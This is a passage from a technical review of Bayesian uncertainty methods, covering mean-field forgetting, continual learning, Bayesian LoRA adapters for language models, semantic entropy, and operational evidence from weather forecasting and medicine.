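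The two-weight linear model shows how a mean-field Gaussian can lose its fit to earlier data. The prior and noise variances are 1. The first batch has ten examples at $(1, 1)$ and the second has ten at $(1, 0)$, all with the label 2, so the weights $(2, 0)$ fit both. The table compares the exact posterior with a mean-field Gaussian fitted to one batch at a time, with each result used as the prior for the next.

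| Method | Order of the batches | Mean of $w_1$ | Mean of $w_2$ | Forecast at $(1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | Either | 1.83 | 0.15 | 1.98 |
| Mean-field | $(1, 0)$, then $(1, 1)$ | 1.83 | 0.15 | 1.98 |
| Mean-field | $(1, 1)$, then $(1, 0)$ | 1.45 | 0.95 | 2.40 |

After the batch at $(1, 1)$, both weights have a mean of 0.95. The exact posterior also constrains their sum to be close to 2, but a mean-field Gaussian can't represent that constraint because it treats the weights as independent. When the second batch pushes $w_1$ up, $w_2$ should go down to keep the sum constant, but under the mean-field Gaussian $w_2$ doesn't move. The mean-field prediction at $(1, 1)$ therefore rises from 1.90 to 2.40, although no example contradicted the earlier labels.

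Continual learning depends on this step, but approximate posteriors can still be useful. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, on one book after another. The loss on the first book soon rose with ordinary training, but it stayed low when the Laplace approximation from each book was used as the prior for the next. The approximation therefore reduced forgetting compared with ordinary training, although Pituk and colleagues show that approximate posteriors forget more than an exact one.

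In active learning, an inconsistent update can make the model choose a poor example to label next. This may be one reason why model uncertainty did so little in the probly experiments, and why the mean-field networks of Foong and colleagues did worse with examples they had chosen than with random ones. *Martingale Posterior Neural Networks for Fast Sequential Decision Making* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by dropping the posterior over weights. Its network represents the forecast for the next observation directly and updates it after each observation with a fast formula similar to a Kalman filter, a classical method for tracking a changing quantity.

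### Gaussians over adapters in language models

Few people retrain all the weights of a large language model. People often train low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead, which keep the original weight matrix $W$ fixed and add a small correction $sBA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow trained matrices and $s$ is a fixed scale. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the correction has 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. A diagonal Gaussian over these weights takes almost no memory, and even a full covariance matrix would take only about 17 gigabytes.

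Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves their product unchanged, so adapters can be rescaled in the same way as the product network $w_1 w_2 x$, and linearised Laplace is again the natural choice.

Yang, Robeyns and others fitted Laplace approximations to adapters in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2024) and found better calibration than with ordinary fine-tuning. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* later reported lower ECE and better accuracy with IVON than with either method. These gains are over networks whose confidence had not been corrected. Fine-tuning on a small data set tends to produce overconfidence that temperature scaling removes with a few held-out answers, so the informative comparison is with a temperature-scaled adapter or a small ensemble of adapters, each of which takes little memory.

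*Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* used a Laplace approximation in its Llama adapter experiment, which involved a sequence of books. Its sampling experiment used no adapters. It fine-tuned Llama 3 on science textbooks with ten parallel chains and treated 218 million weights in the last attention layer as uncertain. Sommer and Rügamer mistakenly list these Llama experiments among the successes in sampling adapters.

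The test was to distinguish 100 scientific statements in English, each missing its last word, from the same statements in Samoan. Model uncertainty was measured as the entropy of the averaged forecast minus the average entropy of the ten networks' forecasts. If all ten networks give two words a probability of 0.5 each, the difference is 0 because their forecasts are identical. If five networks give one word a probability of 1 and the other five give the other word a probability of 1, the averaged forecast is the same but the difference is 0.69.

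This measure separated the languages with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the total entropy of the averaged forecast, 0.80 for a single ordinary fine-tuned network, and 0.62 for Llama 3 before fine-tuning. One long chain didn't improve model uncertainty, probably because it stayed around a single peak. The experiment didn't include an ensemble of ten ordinary fine-tuned networks, so the gain may come from using ten networks rather than from sampling. Sampling also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar text, with a loss of 4.40 against 4.20, though both improved on the 4.68 before fine-tuning. Samoan is also an easy case, since a simple language detector would separate the languages too.

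The ResNet-18 study also compared sampling with an ensemble on a language model with 10.8 million weights, trained on Shakespeare's plays in modern English. Perplexity (lower is better) was 5.04 for one network, 4.78 with one chain, 4.45 for an ensemble of four and 4.30 with four chains. As with the ResNet-18, the ensemble improved on one network by more than a single chain did, and adding sampling to the ensemble helped a little more.

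The role of a weight posterior is less clear for longer answers. A question may have many good answers, and spreading probability over them is not a sign that the model lacks knowledge. Sommer and Rügamer accept that the benefits are unclear for open-ended writing, but expect more where a language model acts as a classifier, as in medical triage. Semantic entropy, which probly includes, uses one set of weights. It generates several answers, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If nine of ten answers name Paris and one names Lyon, the entropy is 0.33. If all ten give the same wrong city, the entropy is 0 and the method misses the error.

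### Evidence from systems in use

Nearly all of these results come from stored test sets. Hofman and colleagues write that people still make limited use of uncertainty methods in practice, which they blame on scattered software without shared tests. Sommer and Rügamer write the same about sampling for Bayesian networks, but blame persistent misconceptions about how much computation sampling needs.

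Weather forecasting has a clear operational record. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and others, 2025) describes DeepMind's approach, which combines a deep ensemble of several separately trained networks with random perturbations inside each one. Training adjusts the perturbations to improve a proper score on past weather, without a prior or Bayes' rule. Forecasters can check the results every day, which is rare in other fields.

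In medicine, the evidence is mostly retrospective. The chest X-ray results above used archived images, and the study of clinical priors by Lechuga Lopez and colleagues used old hospital records. Such tests can measure calibration, but they can't show whether doctors make better decisions when they see the forecast, or whether the calibration lasts when the hospital changes its scanner. Answering either question requires following a system after its introduction. A new scanner is also a form of distribution shift, under which accurate posteriors did worse than simpler methods.
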